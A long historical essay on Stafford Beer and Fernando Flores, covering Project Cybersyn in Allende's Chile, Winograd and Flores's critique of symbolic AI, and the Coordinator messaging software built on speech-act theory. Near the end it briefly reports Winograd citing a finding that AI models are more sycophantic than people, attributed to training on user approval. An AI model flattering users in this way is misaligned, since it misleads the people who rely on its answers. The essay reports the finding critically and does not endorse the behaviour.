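# Stafford Beer and Fernando Flores: from Project Cybersyn to a critique of symbolic AI

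## Project Cybersyn and Flores's route from Santiago to California

Stafford Beer (1926–2002) was a British management consultant who applied cybernetics, the science of feedback, communication and self-regulation, to companies and governments. Fernando Flores (born 1943) is a Chilean engineer who served in the government of Salvador Allende, the socialist elected president in 1970. Between 1971 and 1973 they worked on Project Cybersyn, an attempt to manage Chile's nationalised industries with telex machines and time on one computer. A military coup ended the project, and the new regime imprisoned Flores. He later settled in California, where he and the artificial intelligence researcher Terry Winograd wrote *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which argues that a program cannot come to understand anything by applying rules to symbols.

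### Beer's management cybernetics

Beer never took a degree. War service interrupted his philosophy studies, and afterwards he went into the steel industry. In 1950 a friend gave him *Cybernetics*, a book by the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener about control and communication in animals and machines. Beer wanted to apply cybernetics to factories. As the historian Eden Medina explains in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2012), he redefined it as the "science of effective organization", and his version is known as management cybernetics.

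The basic quantity in Beer's cybernetics is variety, the number of distinguishable states a system can be in. A factory that reports ten indicators, each either normal or abnormal, has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states. With twenty indicators, it has more than a million.

In the 1950s, the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby worked out a limit on how well anyone can control such a system. Suppose a system can suffer D disturbances, its regulator has R responses, and two different disturbances met with the same response always lead to different outcomes. Then the regulator cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. A manager with 32 responses to 1,024 disturbances faces at least 32 possible outcomes, and would need 1,024 responses to guarantee a single one. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety, usually shortened to "only variety can absorb variety."

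No minister has a million responses, so Beer wanted most of the variety dealt with before it reached the top. If a plant's own staff look after eight of the ten indicators, head office has only two to watch, with four possible states instead of 1,024. This is why Beer used the word "control" in an unusual sense. According to *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, he meant a system's capacity to regulate itself and survive change. He thought control as domination was oppressive, and also unworkable because the dominating party never has enough variety.

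His viable system model described how to organise for this. He modelled it on the human nervous system, from which he derived five levels that he thought any lasting organisation must have. The table shows how the Cybersyn team applied them to a single state firm and to CORFO, the state development corporation that ran the nationalised industries.

| Level | Task | In a state firm | In CORFO |
|---|---|---|---|
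| System 1 | Do the work | Individual plants | Committees for sectors such as textiles or steel |
| System 2 | Carry information between units and upwards | Information unit | Telex network and data processing |
| System 3 | Run daily operations | Operations manager | General administration |
| System 4 | Plan ahead | Development office | Operations room and economic simulator |
| System 5 | Set the overall direction | Board and state-appointed manager | Executive vice-president |

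The model is recursive, so each firm inside CORFO is a viable system with its own five levels, as is each plant inside the firm. Levels 4 and 5 step in only when the lower ones fail to solve a problem in time. This was only a plan for Chilean industry. According to Medina's *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014), most state firms had no System 4, and the chain of management in the diagrams does not match any documented practice.

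### Flores's letter and who did what

Flores had come across Beer's ideas as an engineering student at the Catholic University in Santiago. Beer's consultancy, SIGMA, had contracts with the Chilean steel industry and railways, and took on students to finish the work. Flores read Beer's books, taught operations research (the mathematical study of how to run complex operations), and in 1969 helped found a small party that joined Allende's coalition. When he was 28, the new government made him general technical manager, the third-highest post at CORFO.

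By the end of 1971 the state had taken over the large mines and 68 other private companies, and managing them was getting out of hand. Workers sometimes seized factories on their own initiative, and fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the first year were on the government's original list. The government sent in managers called interventors to run the firms, and divided the posts among the coalition parties with little regard for competence.

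On 13 July 1971 Flores wrote to Beer that he could now apply "scientific views on management and organization" on a national scale, and asked for advice. Raúl Espejo told Gómez-Venegas (2023, *Frictions*) that he and Juan Bulnes, both colleagues of Flores at CORFO, helped him with the English. Beer answered that he would give up any of his retainer contracts for the chance to take part. They met in a London club the next month, where they spoke a mixture of French, English and Latin. Beer flew to Santiago in November.

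On 12 November Beer explained the model to Allende, who had trained as a pathologist and took to the biology at once. Allende wanted the system to be decentralising, open to workers' participation and anti-bureaucratic. When Beer reached System 5, which he had meant for the president, Allende said, "At last, the people." Beer told Medina this story some thirty years later, and his interpreter confirmed it.

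Beer designed Cybersyn, and half a century later Espejo still called it Beer's brainchild in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022). Beer held the title of scientific director, but he made only eleven visits to Chile, of about two weeks each. Flores, as political director, made the project possible. He chose the first team, mostly from his friends, found Beer's fee of 500 dollars a day in CORFO's budget, and used his contacts to get whatever else was needed. Espejo directed the work from day to day. He got the model from Beer's own manuscript, and in Cuadernos de Beauchef's *Nostalgia del futuro* (2021) he recalls that Beer explained it to the group in long sessions and that learning it was not easy.

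### The four parts

ECOM, the government's computing company, owned four mainframes but could spare time on only one. So Beer planned a system with one central computer and, everywhere else, telex machines, which print messages on a distant machine.

The telex network, Cybernet, was the only part the government used regularly. Accounts differ on how many machines the team found for it. Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*, writes that the state telecommunications company, ENTEL, had 400 in storage, bought by the previous government and never installed. Gómez-Venegas cites an inventory from April 1973 that lists only 265 ENTEL machines, 50 of them in stock. He concludes that any machines found were fewer and belonged to the state post and telegraph company. The inventory was taken more than a year after the find, so it does not settle the question, but it is hard to reconcile with 400 spare machines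 at ENTEL.

Cyberstride, the monitoring software, came in two versions. Consultants at Arthur Andersen in London wrote a temporary one, which produced its first printout on 21 March 1972, and ECOM engineers under Isaquino Benadof built a permanent one. The software used Bayesian forecasting to estimate whether an unusual figure was a passing blip, a jump to a new level or the start of a trend, revising the probability of each as new figures arrived. Cyberstride did run, but it is unclear how much of the economy it covered. Medina writes that 26.7 per cent of nationalised firms, more than a hundred, were due to be in the system by May 1973. Benadof told Gómez-Venegas that it handled data from about 20 factories before the coup. Benadof's figure is the better guide to what the computer processed, because Medina's probably includes firms with any connection to the project.

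The economic simulator, CHECO, never got past experiments. Ron Anderton, an operations researcher, did most of the work in England, with a Chilean team checking his calculations. The first runs on national statistics gave poor results, which Beer's group blamed on the age of the data.

The operations room is the part of Cybersyn best known from photographs. It was a hexagon with seven fibreglass chairs, and buttons in the armrests changed what appeared on the wall screens. Slide projectors behind the screens showed flow diagrams that graphic designers had drawn by hand. The prototype was finished in the last days of 1972, and on 30 December Allende sat in one of the chairs and pressed a button. The room's functions were very limited, and nobody ever ran the economy from it.

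### One figure's journey

An ECOM manual from 1972 gives the example of a textile firm's polyester stock. Before anyone could report this figure, an engineer had to visit the plant and draw a "quantified flowchart", a diagram of the production process that showed the ratio of actual level to capacity for each step. A step running at 95 per cent of capacity is a likely bottleneck. The engineer used the chart to pick about five indicators to watch and set a normal range for each.

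The team had instructions to do this with the workers, but Medina found that engineers often talked down to workers or dealt only with managers. Tomás Kohn, who modelled the textile sector, complained to Beer in 1973 that managers accepted the work only insofar as it made traditional management more effective.

Polyester then got a code, TEXSAIMPEXISTENPOLSTW. The first three letters stand for textiles, the next five for the firm and the following twelve for "existencia" (stock) of polyester. Once a day someone at the factory, probably from the operations department, wrote the value on a paper form, and a secretary typed the code, date and number into the telex. Gómez-Venegas reconstructed this stage from interviews and offers it as informed conjecture. At ECOM, technicians entered the figure into the mainframe, which compared it with the normal range and with past values. Normal figures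 went no further, but an abnormal one triggered an alert, which Beer called an "algedonic" signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure.

The system was designed to alert only the firm at first. Its manager would have a fixed time to solve the problem as he or she saw fit. If that time ran out, the alert would go to the sector committee, then to CORFO's administration, and finally to the operations room. Beer called setting these delays "designing freedom", since a firm's independence depended on how long it had to solve a problem before others were told.

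In practice, the alerts did not travel this way. Telexes quoted in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* show ECOM notifying the firm, CORFO's telex room and Espejo at the same time. Benadof recalled that his office processed the day's data each afternoon and sent the results to CORFO without telling the individual managers at all. Either way, the firms lost the delay that was the design's main protection for local autonomy. The software did not enforce that delay. It depended on an agreement about whom to notify first, which a team in a hurry did not keep.

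### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 some 40,000 truck owners stopped work in protest against the government. They refused to carry food, fuel and raw materials, and blocked roads to stop others from doing so. Business associations joined them and locked out their employees.

Flores proposed a command centre in the presidential palace for about 35 people: the president, the cabinet, party leaders and trade unionists. He set up others for transport, industry, energy, banking, agriculture, health and supplies. The telex network connected the centres, and the government extended it beyond industry, from Arica in the far north to Punta Arenas in the far south. Twenty machines ran at once in the CORFO telex room. A firm short of fuel could ask its sector committee for help, and the committee would ask other firms. Other messages might report that a road was clear. Beer estimated the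 traffic at 2,000 messages a day. Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, credited the network with coordinating the 200 trucks still run by people loyal to the government. The strike ended on 2 November with Allende still in office.

People inside and outside the project who used the network agreed afterwards that it had helped the government survive. Their agreement is good evidence that the network was useful, but weaker evidence of how much it mattered. Beer's number is an estimate, and Silva's comes from an interview decades later. Two hundred trucks could not replace the strikers' fleet, so the telex can only have helped to send a few vehicles where they were needed most. Meanwhile, workers guarded factories, adapted machines to new tasks and handed out goods themselves, and Allende brought three senior officers into his cabinet. The strike also did not test Beer's larger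 design, because the government needed a fast way for people to ask each other for things, and neither the forecasting software nor the operations room had any part in that. "Forget technology," Flores told Medina; the network consisted of "normal people". Medina reasonably finds this too simple, since those people were communicating by telex.

Afterwards the network supplied a daily report on production and transport. Its data was a few days old, whereas the government had previously waited six months. When truckers struck again in August 1973, the network could still show which roads were open but could not prevent attacks on the trucks using them.

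### From minister to prisoner to doctoral student

Flores believed that Allende made him minister of economics because of how he had handled the strike. He moved to the finance ministry at the end of December 1972, and in August 1973, aged 30, became general secretary of the government. By then he doubted that Cybersyn could do much about inflation, hoarding or the threat of a coup, while Beer was planning to extend it to the whole of government. Early in 1973 Flores, Espejo and their colleague Herman Schwember telexed Beer their objections to a speech he had drafted. They questioned his treatment of the revolution as a problem of control, and Espejo pointed out that power was also a problem. Beer replied that he could not write his next book in one lecture. That year he complained that his relationship with Flores had almost completely collapsed.

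The armed forces seized power on 11 September 1973, and Allende died in the palace. Officers questioned the Cybersyn team but soon lost interest, and one soldier attacked the slides from the operations room with a knife. Flores, who had been in the palace with Allende, spent the next three years as a political prisoner. According to *Siri, Who Is Terry Winograd?*, a strategy+business profile of his later co-author, friends and family smuggled philosophy books to him in prison, and he came out immersed in phenomenology, the study of the structures of experience. Amnesty International negotiated on his behalf, and in 1976 he left with his family for Palo Alto, where he found a research post in Stanford's computer science department.

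Winograd, born in 1946, was already at Stanford. He had become known as a doctoral student at MIT for SHRDLU, a program he wrote between 1968 and 1970. Stanford University's *SHRDLU* page describes a simple typed dialogue about toy blocks on a display screen. Told to pick up a red block, the program analysed the grammar of the sentence, searched its record of the scene for a matching block, checked whether anything had to come off the top first, and then moved the block on the screen. It could also answer questions about what it had done and why. It dealt only with this simulated scene, using facts and procedures Winograd had supplied in advance. In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), he describes then moving to the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and to language research at Xerox PARC, the copier company's research centre in Palo Alto.

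Winograd has said that meeting Flores changed his life. Their conversations helped persuade him that artificial intelligence, including his own work, rested on a mistaken picture of thinking, and they began writing a book together. Meanwhile, Flores was studying at Berkeley, where his teachers included Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, and John Searle, a leading theorist of speech acts, the things people do by speaking. He received his doctorate there in 1982 for a dissertation on communication in offices. His book with Winograd came out in 1986 and criticised SHRDLU, among other programs.

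## The argument that symbolic AI cannot understand

Most AI in the early 1980s was symbolic. Programmers wrote down facts as symbols standing for things in the world and added rules for deriving further facts, which the computer then applied. Winograd and Flores argued that no program of this kind could understand language, however many facts it held. In their view, people make sense of what they hear using a shared understanding that nobody can write out in full. A symbolic program has only what someone has written out, so it fails in situations its designer did not anticipate. Winograd and Flores supported this with two further arguments, one from biology and one about promises.

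### The rationalistic tradition

Winograd and Flores argued against the view that thinking consists of manipulating representations of an objective world. They called this view the rationalistic tradition and summarized it in three steps: describe the situation as objects with definite properties, find general rules about such objects, and apply the rules to reach a conclusion. In a 1987 talk, which Gams, Paprzycki and Wu reprinted in *Mind &lt;&gt; Computer* (1995), Winograd traced the idea to Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described reasoning as a kind of addition, and to Leibniz, who hoped that philosophers would one day settle their disputes by calculation.

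The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon turned the idea into the hypothesis that a physical symbol system, meaning a machine that stores symbols and transforms them by rules, has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" meant that anything intelligent will turn out on analysis to be such a system, and "sufficient" meant that people can organise a large enough one to be intelligent.

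Winograd took an example from expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. One rule identified a spilled material as sulphuric acid if it tested positive for sulphate. This works at a plant where the acid is the only sulphate in the tanks, but it can fail elsewhere because dissolved Epsom salts also test positive. The rule's writer knew the plant, but the program contains none of that knowledge and would report acid wherever the test was positive. The designer can add a rule about Epsom salts after the first mistake, but Winograd and Flores argued that the program itself has no way to detect that something is missing.

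### What a sentence leaves out

Winograd and Flores called what symbolic AI lacked "background", the unstated, shared understanding against which words and actions make sense. Winograd had devised a pair of sentences in the early 1970s that shows how much ordinary language depends on it. In "The councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," readers at once take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", readers take "they" to mean the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same.

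To get this right by rule, a programmer might store the facts that councils are responsible for public order, that demonstrations sometimes turn violent, and that officials refuse permits to people they think dangerous. The rule then fails in a story where the councilmen advocate violence because they want a riot as an excuse for arrests. The programmer can add a rule about excuses, but that rule will have exceptions too. SHRDLU avoided this problem because, as Winograd (1973) explained, he had picked a "mini-world" small enough for the program to know deeply.

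Background also affects what counts as true. In one of the book's examples, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the aubergine. This doesn't help a thirsty person, though it might be a fair answer for someone worried about damp. Whether the answer is right depends on why the person is asking, which is not stated in the question.

Winograd and Flores drew part of their theory from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976). Heidegger pointed out that a carpenter at work does not think of the hammer as an object with a weight and a shape, and notices it only when it slips or breaks. Winograd and Flores called such an interruption a breakdown. In their view, people describe things as objects with properties mainly when ordinary activity has gone wrong, so a programmer who builds a symbolic system from such descriptions leaves out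 the ordinary activity.

Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900–2002) also thought that nobody could have any view of the world without prejudice, in the literal sense of a judgement made beforehand, though prejudice is usually seen as a distortion. Winograd and Flores (1986) followed him in *Understanding Computers and Cognition*: "Our implicit beliefs and assumptions cannot all be made explicit." Spelling out one assumption requires words whose meaning depends on others, so nobody can set all their assumptions aside at once in order to list them.

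### Frogs and promises

The argument from biology came from Humberto Maturana (1928–2021), a Chilean biologist who had studied frogs' eyes. Some cells in a frog's retina respond to small, dark, moving spots, and the frog snaps at whatever sets them off. Maturana thought that nothing in the frog stands for a fly, and that "representation" is only an observer's way of describing what the frog does. In his account, the frog's nervous system has changed over its own life and its ancestors' lives so that it snaps in situations where there is usually food. Structural coupling was his term for the way an organism and its surroundings come to fit each other through such a history. If he was right, researchers in symbolic AI had copied an observer's description of behaviour and mistaken it for the mechanism that produces it.

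The weakest part of the case is the argument that symbolic AI cannot understand because brains have no representations. Many neuroscientists would reject the premise. Some cells in a rat's brain fire when the rat is in a particular place, and neuroscientists commonly call this a representation of the place. Even if the premise is true, it does not follow that a machine with representations cannot understand. Winograd and Flores would also have to show that there is only one way to understand.

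The argument about promises does not depend on how brains work. Someone who says "I'll be there at six" has made a commitment, and others can complain if that person doesn't turn up. A program can print the same words, but only the people who built or run it can be held responsible for them. Winograd and Flores held that using language fundamentally means making commitments, so they concluded that a program does not really use language.

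In the preface, Flores and Winograd list "Can computers think?" among questions they address "not so much to solve them as to dissolve them". They wanted designers to build tools that suit what people are already doing, rather than machines that imitate people.

### Objections and replies

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", disagreed. In a short note, *Winograd's vagueness* (McCarthy, 1986), he offered to defend the "rationalistic orientation" if Winograd would bother to present some of the attack. But he admitted that some of the book's examples posed problems for the formal methods of the day. He especially liked the examples of the refrigerator, the frog and the hammer.

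McCarthy expected better logic to deal with them. In non-monotonic reasoning, for example, a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. A program told that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, then withdraws that conclusion when told that Tweety is a penguin. McCarthy was also working on a formal way to state the context in which a statement holds. This would help with the refrigerator example if the program had already been given the context. But working out whether the person is thirsty or worried about damp is the hard part, and it takes background.

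In 1987 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* ran a set of reviews of *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. The reviewers included Stefik and Bobrow (1987), AI researchers at Xerox PARC. Bobrow had designed a knowledge representation language with Winograd in the 1970s. Suchman (1987), an anthropologist at the same laboratory, had studied how people depart from their plans. William Clancey, who worked on expert systems, had already issued his review as a Stanford report, *Review of Winograd and Flores' understanding computers and cognition* (1986), subtitled "a favorable interpretation". Clancey thought the book opposed illusions, not technology, and Winograd and Flores quoted this with approval when they answered the reviews.

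Critics at the time complained that the book made a straw man of AI, and that "rationalistic tradition" was too loose a label to argue with. Winograd and Flores replied that a tradition is a shared history that nobody designs, and that it would be foolish to ignore one for lack of a precise definition. That is partly fair, but it makes the label hard to test. They could have given a better answer by citing Newell and Simon, who held the view under attack and had stated it as a hypothesis that could turn out false.

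Critics also asked what "cannot be made explicit" means. It could mean that the list of assumptions is too long to finish in practice, or that no list would be enough even in principle. Winograd and Flores's reply suggests the second, since they denied that background is a set of beliefs. They thought of it as something closer to a skill, which people pick up by living among others. But if background is a skill, the fact that nobody can write it down shows only that programmers cannot put it into a machine by hand. The argument must also assume that a machine has no other way to get it.

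### Machines that learn

Neural networks were another approach to AI, about as old as the symbolic one. A neural network consists of many simple connected units and learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections. Hubert Dreyfus, who had taught Flores at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart discussed such networks in a 1988 essay that is also in *Mind &lt;&gt; Computer*. They thought that networks might prove Heidegger right, because a trained network can behave sensibly without containing a theory of its subject. One of their examples was a network that Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships. A few of its units came to roughly match features that people use, such as generation and nationality, but most matched nothing that anyone could name.

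The brothers also warned that the problem of common sense might recur in networks. A network has to extend its examples to new cases of the same kind, and people's sense of what is reasonable determines what counts as the same kind. A designer can build that sense into a network for a toy problem. The brothers suggested that a network might have to share human needs and emotions, and have a human-like body, to apply that sense in general.

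Language models have since tested that suggestion. A language model is a neural network that learns mostly by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text. Nobody programs it with the fact that councils worry about public order. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made up of sentence pairs like the one about the councilmen, and by the end of 2019 a language model was getting about 90 per cent of them right. The councilmen sentence itself is no longer a useful test, because its answer is all over the web, but today's models can handle new sentences of the same sort without having bodies. Winograd and Flores were right that nobody could write the background down, but wrong to infer that a computer could not have it. Nearly everything people write reflects some of that background, and a network can learn a great deal of it from text.

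This affects three claims in the book differently. The claim about method, that hand-written symbols and rules will not produce common sense, has held up well. In a Boston Review forum (2024), the writer Evgeny Morozov notes that the rules-based approach lost out to neural networks, and that today's AI works on principles far removed from those the philosophical sceptics attacked.

Winograd and Flores also made a forecast about performance, and it was wrong. They saw little future in programs that understand ordinary language or translate it, and hundreds of millions of people now use such programs. The systems are also not limited to what their designers foresaw. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that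 Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. A theorem is weaker evidence about background, because people come closest to making everything explicit in mathematics. A proof checker, which is itself a symbolic program, can verify each step.

Winograd and Flores made a better prediction when they warned in the book that a limited imitation of human abilities would suffer "apparently irregular and incomprehensible breakdowns". *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right on every repeated try and every slightly different version of a question.

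That seems to match the book's prediction, but it only modestly supports the theory behind it. A model that slips at random on 3 per cent of tries will get five in a row right only 86 per cent of the time (0.97^5 ≈ 0.86), so the lower score may come from scattered slips rather than questions the models cannot grasp. The researchers also built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong. Of the errors, 73 per cent came from visual perception, so few can be failures to grasp the kind of social background that the councilmen sentence needs.

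### Understanding and care

The remaining claim is that programs do not understand, no matter what they can do, and Winograd still holds it. The abstract for his 2026 Stanford seminar, *What's up with AI?*, describes language models as having "no real understanding or intention", though they often give the illusion of both. He still thinks they are useful, as long as people supply "the foundation of care".

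Winograd's case now centres on care. In *What's up with AI*, presented at the Topos Institute, Winograd (2025) listed ten supposed differences between humans and computers, from consciousness to autonomy, and then added "Care". He had explained the idea in his reply to Morozov in *The AI We Deserve* (2024), quoting the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn." Winograd thinks this is as true of language models as it was of symbolic programs. He compares them to an official who understands your concern but has to follow the rules. In a profile in The Almanac, he advises keeping AI out of anything where human care is what matters.

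The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite view. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025) they argue that models like ChatGPT understand, know, believe and intend in the full sense. They start from what the models plainly do, such as answering questions. To answer a question, they argue, you generally have to know something, and to know something you have to believe it. For each thing that models supposedly lack, such as a body or motives of their own, they argue either that models have it or that understanding does not require it. They give little weight to the models' mistakes, since people make mistakes too. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

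Anyone who thinks only a creature with concerns can answer will reject their starting point. But Winograd cannot easily use this objection against them, because he says that care is not a form of intelligence. A doctor indifferent to a patient can still understand the disease, so it seems that a machine might understand without caring. In 1986 Winograd and Flores could point to sentences that programs got wrong. Most of that evidence is gone, and the absence of care does not replace it as evidence that machines cannot understand. It is a better reason for not leaving some jobs to a computer, and for not mistaking a machine's politeness for concern.

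Winograd also applies the old point about background to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In the Topos talk, he called it naive to assume that there are general human values which people can put into words. He thinks lists of values tempt people to believe they can state what matters once and for all and then optimise for it. This is a strong objection to relying on a written list, but a weaker one to alignment in general, because a model that picked up background from examples might pick up values in the same way. Learning from examples has its own problems, though. In the same talk, Winograd cited a finding that AI models are 50 per cent more sycophantic than people. A likely cause is that companies train models partly on users' approval, and people tend to approve of answers that flatter them.

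Winograd offers these views as his own, not on behalf of his co-author, Flores. In the reply to Morozov, he describes the theme of Flores's later work as "instilling a culture of commitment" among people who work together.

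## Language as commitment, and the software built on it

Flores's interest in commitment goes back to his Berkeley dissertation, *Management and Communication in the Office of the Future*, where he argued that managing consists largely of making requests and promises and keeping track of them. He and Winograd made this idea the constructive half of their book, and Flores's company, Action Technologies, built an office messaging program based on it.

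### Doing things with words

The idea began with the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, whose lectures came out in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*. Austin pointed out that people often speak to do something rather than to describe something. A registrar who says "I pronounce you husband and wife", for example, marries the couple by saying it. The registrar can get the ceremony wrong, but it would be odd to ask whether the words are true.

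John Searle, who taught Flores, sorted these speech acts into five kinds. Winograd (1987) used this classification as his starting point in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*. An assertive commits the speaker to something being true. With a directive, the speaker tries to get the hearer to do something. Questions and orders are both directives. A commissive commits the speaker to a future action. A declaration changes the facts, as "You're hired" does, and an expressive conveys a feeling, as an apology does.

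Wording alone does not determine which act someone has performed. "It's time for lunch" can be a remark or an instruction, depending on who says it to whom. A promise can be "Okay", a nod or even silence. People rely on background to tell the difference.

Flores concentrated on directives (requests) and commissives (promises) because both concern what someone will do later. If you promise to bring the figures on Thursday, I can plan Thursday's meeting. In *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction* (1988), Flores, Graves and colleagues claimed that people in all cultures and periods coordinate this way, though the forms vary. Programmers adapting the company's software for Italy were told to avoid the Italian word for "request", because in Italy only the government "requests" and other people "invite".

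### Against management as decision-making

Herbert Simon, who worked on AI with Newell and won a Nobel prize for research on how organisations make decisions, saw management differently. He treated managing as more or less the same as deciding. On this view, a manager lists the possible actions, works out the consequences of each, and chooses. Simon knew that nobody can examine every option, and argued that managers settle for one that is good enough.

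Winograd and Flores thought this left out the hardest part. Before anyone can choose the best option, or a good enough one, someone has to work out what the options are from a muddled situation. Suppose sales fall in one region. At first nobody knows whether the trouble is the price, the product or a salesman who has stopped calling on customers. The manager asks the regional head to find out, the regional head promises an answer by Friday, and what they learn may help them define the problem.

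Flores and colleagues used the same argument against two kinds of office software. In their view, management information systems had largely failed because they gave managers more data when a shortage of data was not the problem. Decision support systems helped managers compare options, but were designed for well-defined problems, which are rare in offices.

This is a fair complaint about the software, but it does not refute Simon. Anyone who receives a request has to decide whether to promise, and a theory of requests does not help with that decision. Winograd allowed that people in organisations both process information and act through language, and said the two views differ in focus. That position is easier to defend than the idea that management is really conversation and only looks like decision-making.

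### One request, step by step

Winograd and Flores called their basic unit the conversation for action, a sequence of speech acts, opened by a request or an offer, through which two people get something done. Their book contains a diagram of it, with circles for the possible states of the conversation and arrows for the speech acts that lead from one state to another. For a request from A to B, the main steps are these:

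| Where things stand | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| A has made a request | B promises, refuses or makes a counteroffer, or A withdraws the request |
| B has made a counteroffer | A accepts it, makes another counteroffer or withdraws the request |
| B has promised | B reports that the work is done or cancels the promise, or A withdraws the request |
| B has reported completion | A accepts the report and the conversation ends, or A rejects it and B is still bound by the promise |

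A refusal, a withdrawal or a cancelled promise also ends the conversation.

Suppose Ana is running a meeting on Thursday afternoon. On Monday she asks Ben for a full report on the quarter's spending by Thursday noon. Ben doesn't have time for that, so he makes a counteroffer of a two-page summary. Ana accepts, and Ben has now made a promise.

On Wednesday Ben learns that one department won't have its figures ready, and he cancels his promise. That conversation is over, and Ana has no summary, but she has found out a day early and can look for the figures elsewhere or change the agenda. Ben then offers a summary that leaves out the late department, and Ana accepts this too, so he has made a new promise.

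At eleven on Thursday, Ben reports that the summary is finished. Ana sees that it lacks a comparison with last year. She rejects his report that it is finished, so he is again bound by his promise. He adds the comparison, she declares herself satisfied, and the second conversation ends.

Winograd and Flores used the term "conditions of satisfaction" for what would count as success. Ana didn't mention last year's figures because she assumed a spending summary would include them, but Ben didn't share that assumption. According to Winograd, the conditions depend on how each person understands the request, so such differences are always possible. The diagram shows where people can deal with these differences, but it cannot prevent them. It also leaves out the work itself, whether Ben was right to cancel, and how cancelling might harm him.

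### The Coordinator

Action Technologies launched its program, The Coordinator, in 1986 for IBM-compatible personal computers. Before writing a message, a user first chose whether to open with a request, an offer or a "conversation for possibilities", meaning talk that might lead to action later. Ordinary electronic mail had no such step. After choosing "Request", the user could type anything under the prompt "What is your request?" and set dates for a reply, for completion and for an alert. Flores and colleagues explained that the reply date should leave enough time to get the work done some other way if the answer was no.

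When Ben chose "Answer", the program checked the state of the conversation and showed him the moves that made sense. He could promise, decline, make a counteroffer or report that he had already done the job. He could also send a free-form comment or commit to answering by a certain day. If he picked "Promise", the program wrote "I promise to do as you request", which he could send unchanged. "Decline" then disappeared from his menu, and he had to finish the job or cancel. Both of them could call up lists of the promises they had made, the replies they were waiting for and everything due on a given date.

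The program did all this without interpreting the text of the messages. In one of Winograd's examples, a message consists only of "Noon?", which works as a request between colleagues who often have lunch together. The Coordinator needed no information about the lunches, because the sender had labelled the message as a request.

This followed directly from the book's critique of AI. Since a symbolic program lacks background, people should do the interpreting and let the program handle what they have made explicit. The Coordinator was itself a symbolic program, with a few states and rules for moving between them. That was consistent with the critique, because Winograd and Flores objected to symbolic programs as a route to understanding but not as a way of keeping lists.

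Part of that reasoning is out of date, because a language model could now label most office messages without the sender's help. The rest still holds, because Ana needs to know whether Ben has committed himself, and a program's guess that his message sounds like a promise does not commit him.

Winograd had a smaller part in the company than in the theory. According to strategy+business, he took a year's leave to help Flores set up the company. The Coordinator's 1987 documentation names Flores and three colleagues, but not Winograd. In the 1988 article he and Flores wrote to explain the company's ideas, Flores gave Action Technologies as his address, but Winograd gave Stanford, so he had kept his university post.

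### Talk that is not a request

Much useful talk at work contains neither a request nor a promise, and Winograd used Jens Kaasbøll's study of a Norwegian hospital ward to show what a designer might miss. On one fairly quiet day, nurses spent from 9.30 until 13.25 checking their medicine records against each other. The paperwork itself took at most 30 minutes. Most of the rest was delay, caused by interruptions or by someone else having the papers.

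The nurses spent most of those 30 minutes on small conversations prompted by the records, such as reminding each other of a forgotten test or finding out why a medicine had not arrived. An efficiency expert might want to automate the whole procedure, but Winograd warned that an automatic check could do away with these conversations unless the designer noticed them and made room for them elsewhere. Nobody had built any software for the ward, so the case shows what the theory can help a designer to see, but not whether it leads to better programs.

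### How it worked in offices

There is little evidence of how well The Coordinator worked. Winograd reported that it had improved people's capacity for work and their effectiveness in a variety of settings, but gave no figures. Flores and colleagues, who had an obvious interest in the product, gave none either. They said it worked best in organisations whose members were fairly confident of their position and knew which requests they could refuse without suffering for it.

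Johnson and colleagues, in a 1986 field experiment, and Christine Bullen and John Bennett, in 1990 research on office software, reported less favourable results. Lucy Suchman, one of the book's reviewers, cited both as evidence that users took up some parts of the program, ignored others and made their own arrangements. This counts against the idea that people needed the whole theory to benefit.

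This does not make The Coordinator a failure, though. It had a loyal following, and Mitch Kapor, the founder of Lotus, told strategy+business that its structured messages were "a real eye-opener" for him. The standard for success was also low. Jonathan Grudin observed in *Groupware and Social Dynamics* that few products for groups had done as well as electronic mail and bulletin boards.

### Suchman's objection

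Suchman (1993) also made the best-known criticism of the software, arguing in *Do Categories Have Politics?* that building a system on speech act theory brings with it "an agenda of discipline and control over organization members' actions".

Her first objection was to the theory of language. Researchers who study recordings of real conversations have found that what a speaker means often takes shape as the hearer responds. Someone may say "I was thinking of going to the meeting" without having decided whether it is an offer, a request for company or just news, and the reply helps settle which it is. The Coordinator required the sender to decide what kind of message it was before sending it.

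The second objection concerned who chooses the labels. Suchman borrowed an example from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who had lectured in 1966 about young people and their cars. Adults classed them as "teenagers", but the young drivers called themselves "hotrodders" and decided who belonged to that category and how a member should behave. Suchman concluded that categories imposed from outside are a means of control, and that people resist by making their own. The designers of The Coordinator chose its categories, and the program kept a record that people could later use to hold each other to account.

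Suchman also noticed that Flores and his colleagues offered the program as a cure for a "panicked, confused atmosphere" but said it worked best where everyone's authority was already clear. She thought this made it "a tool for the reproduction of an established social order".

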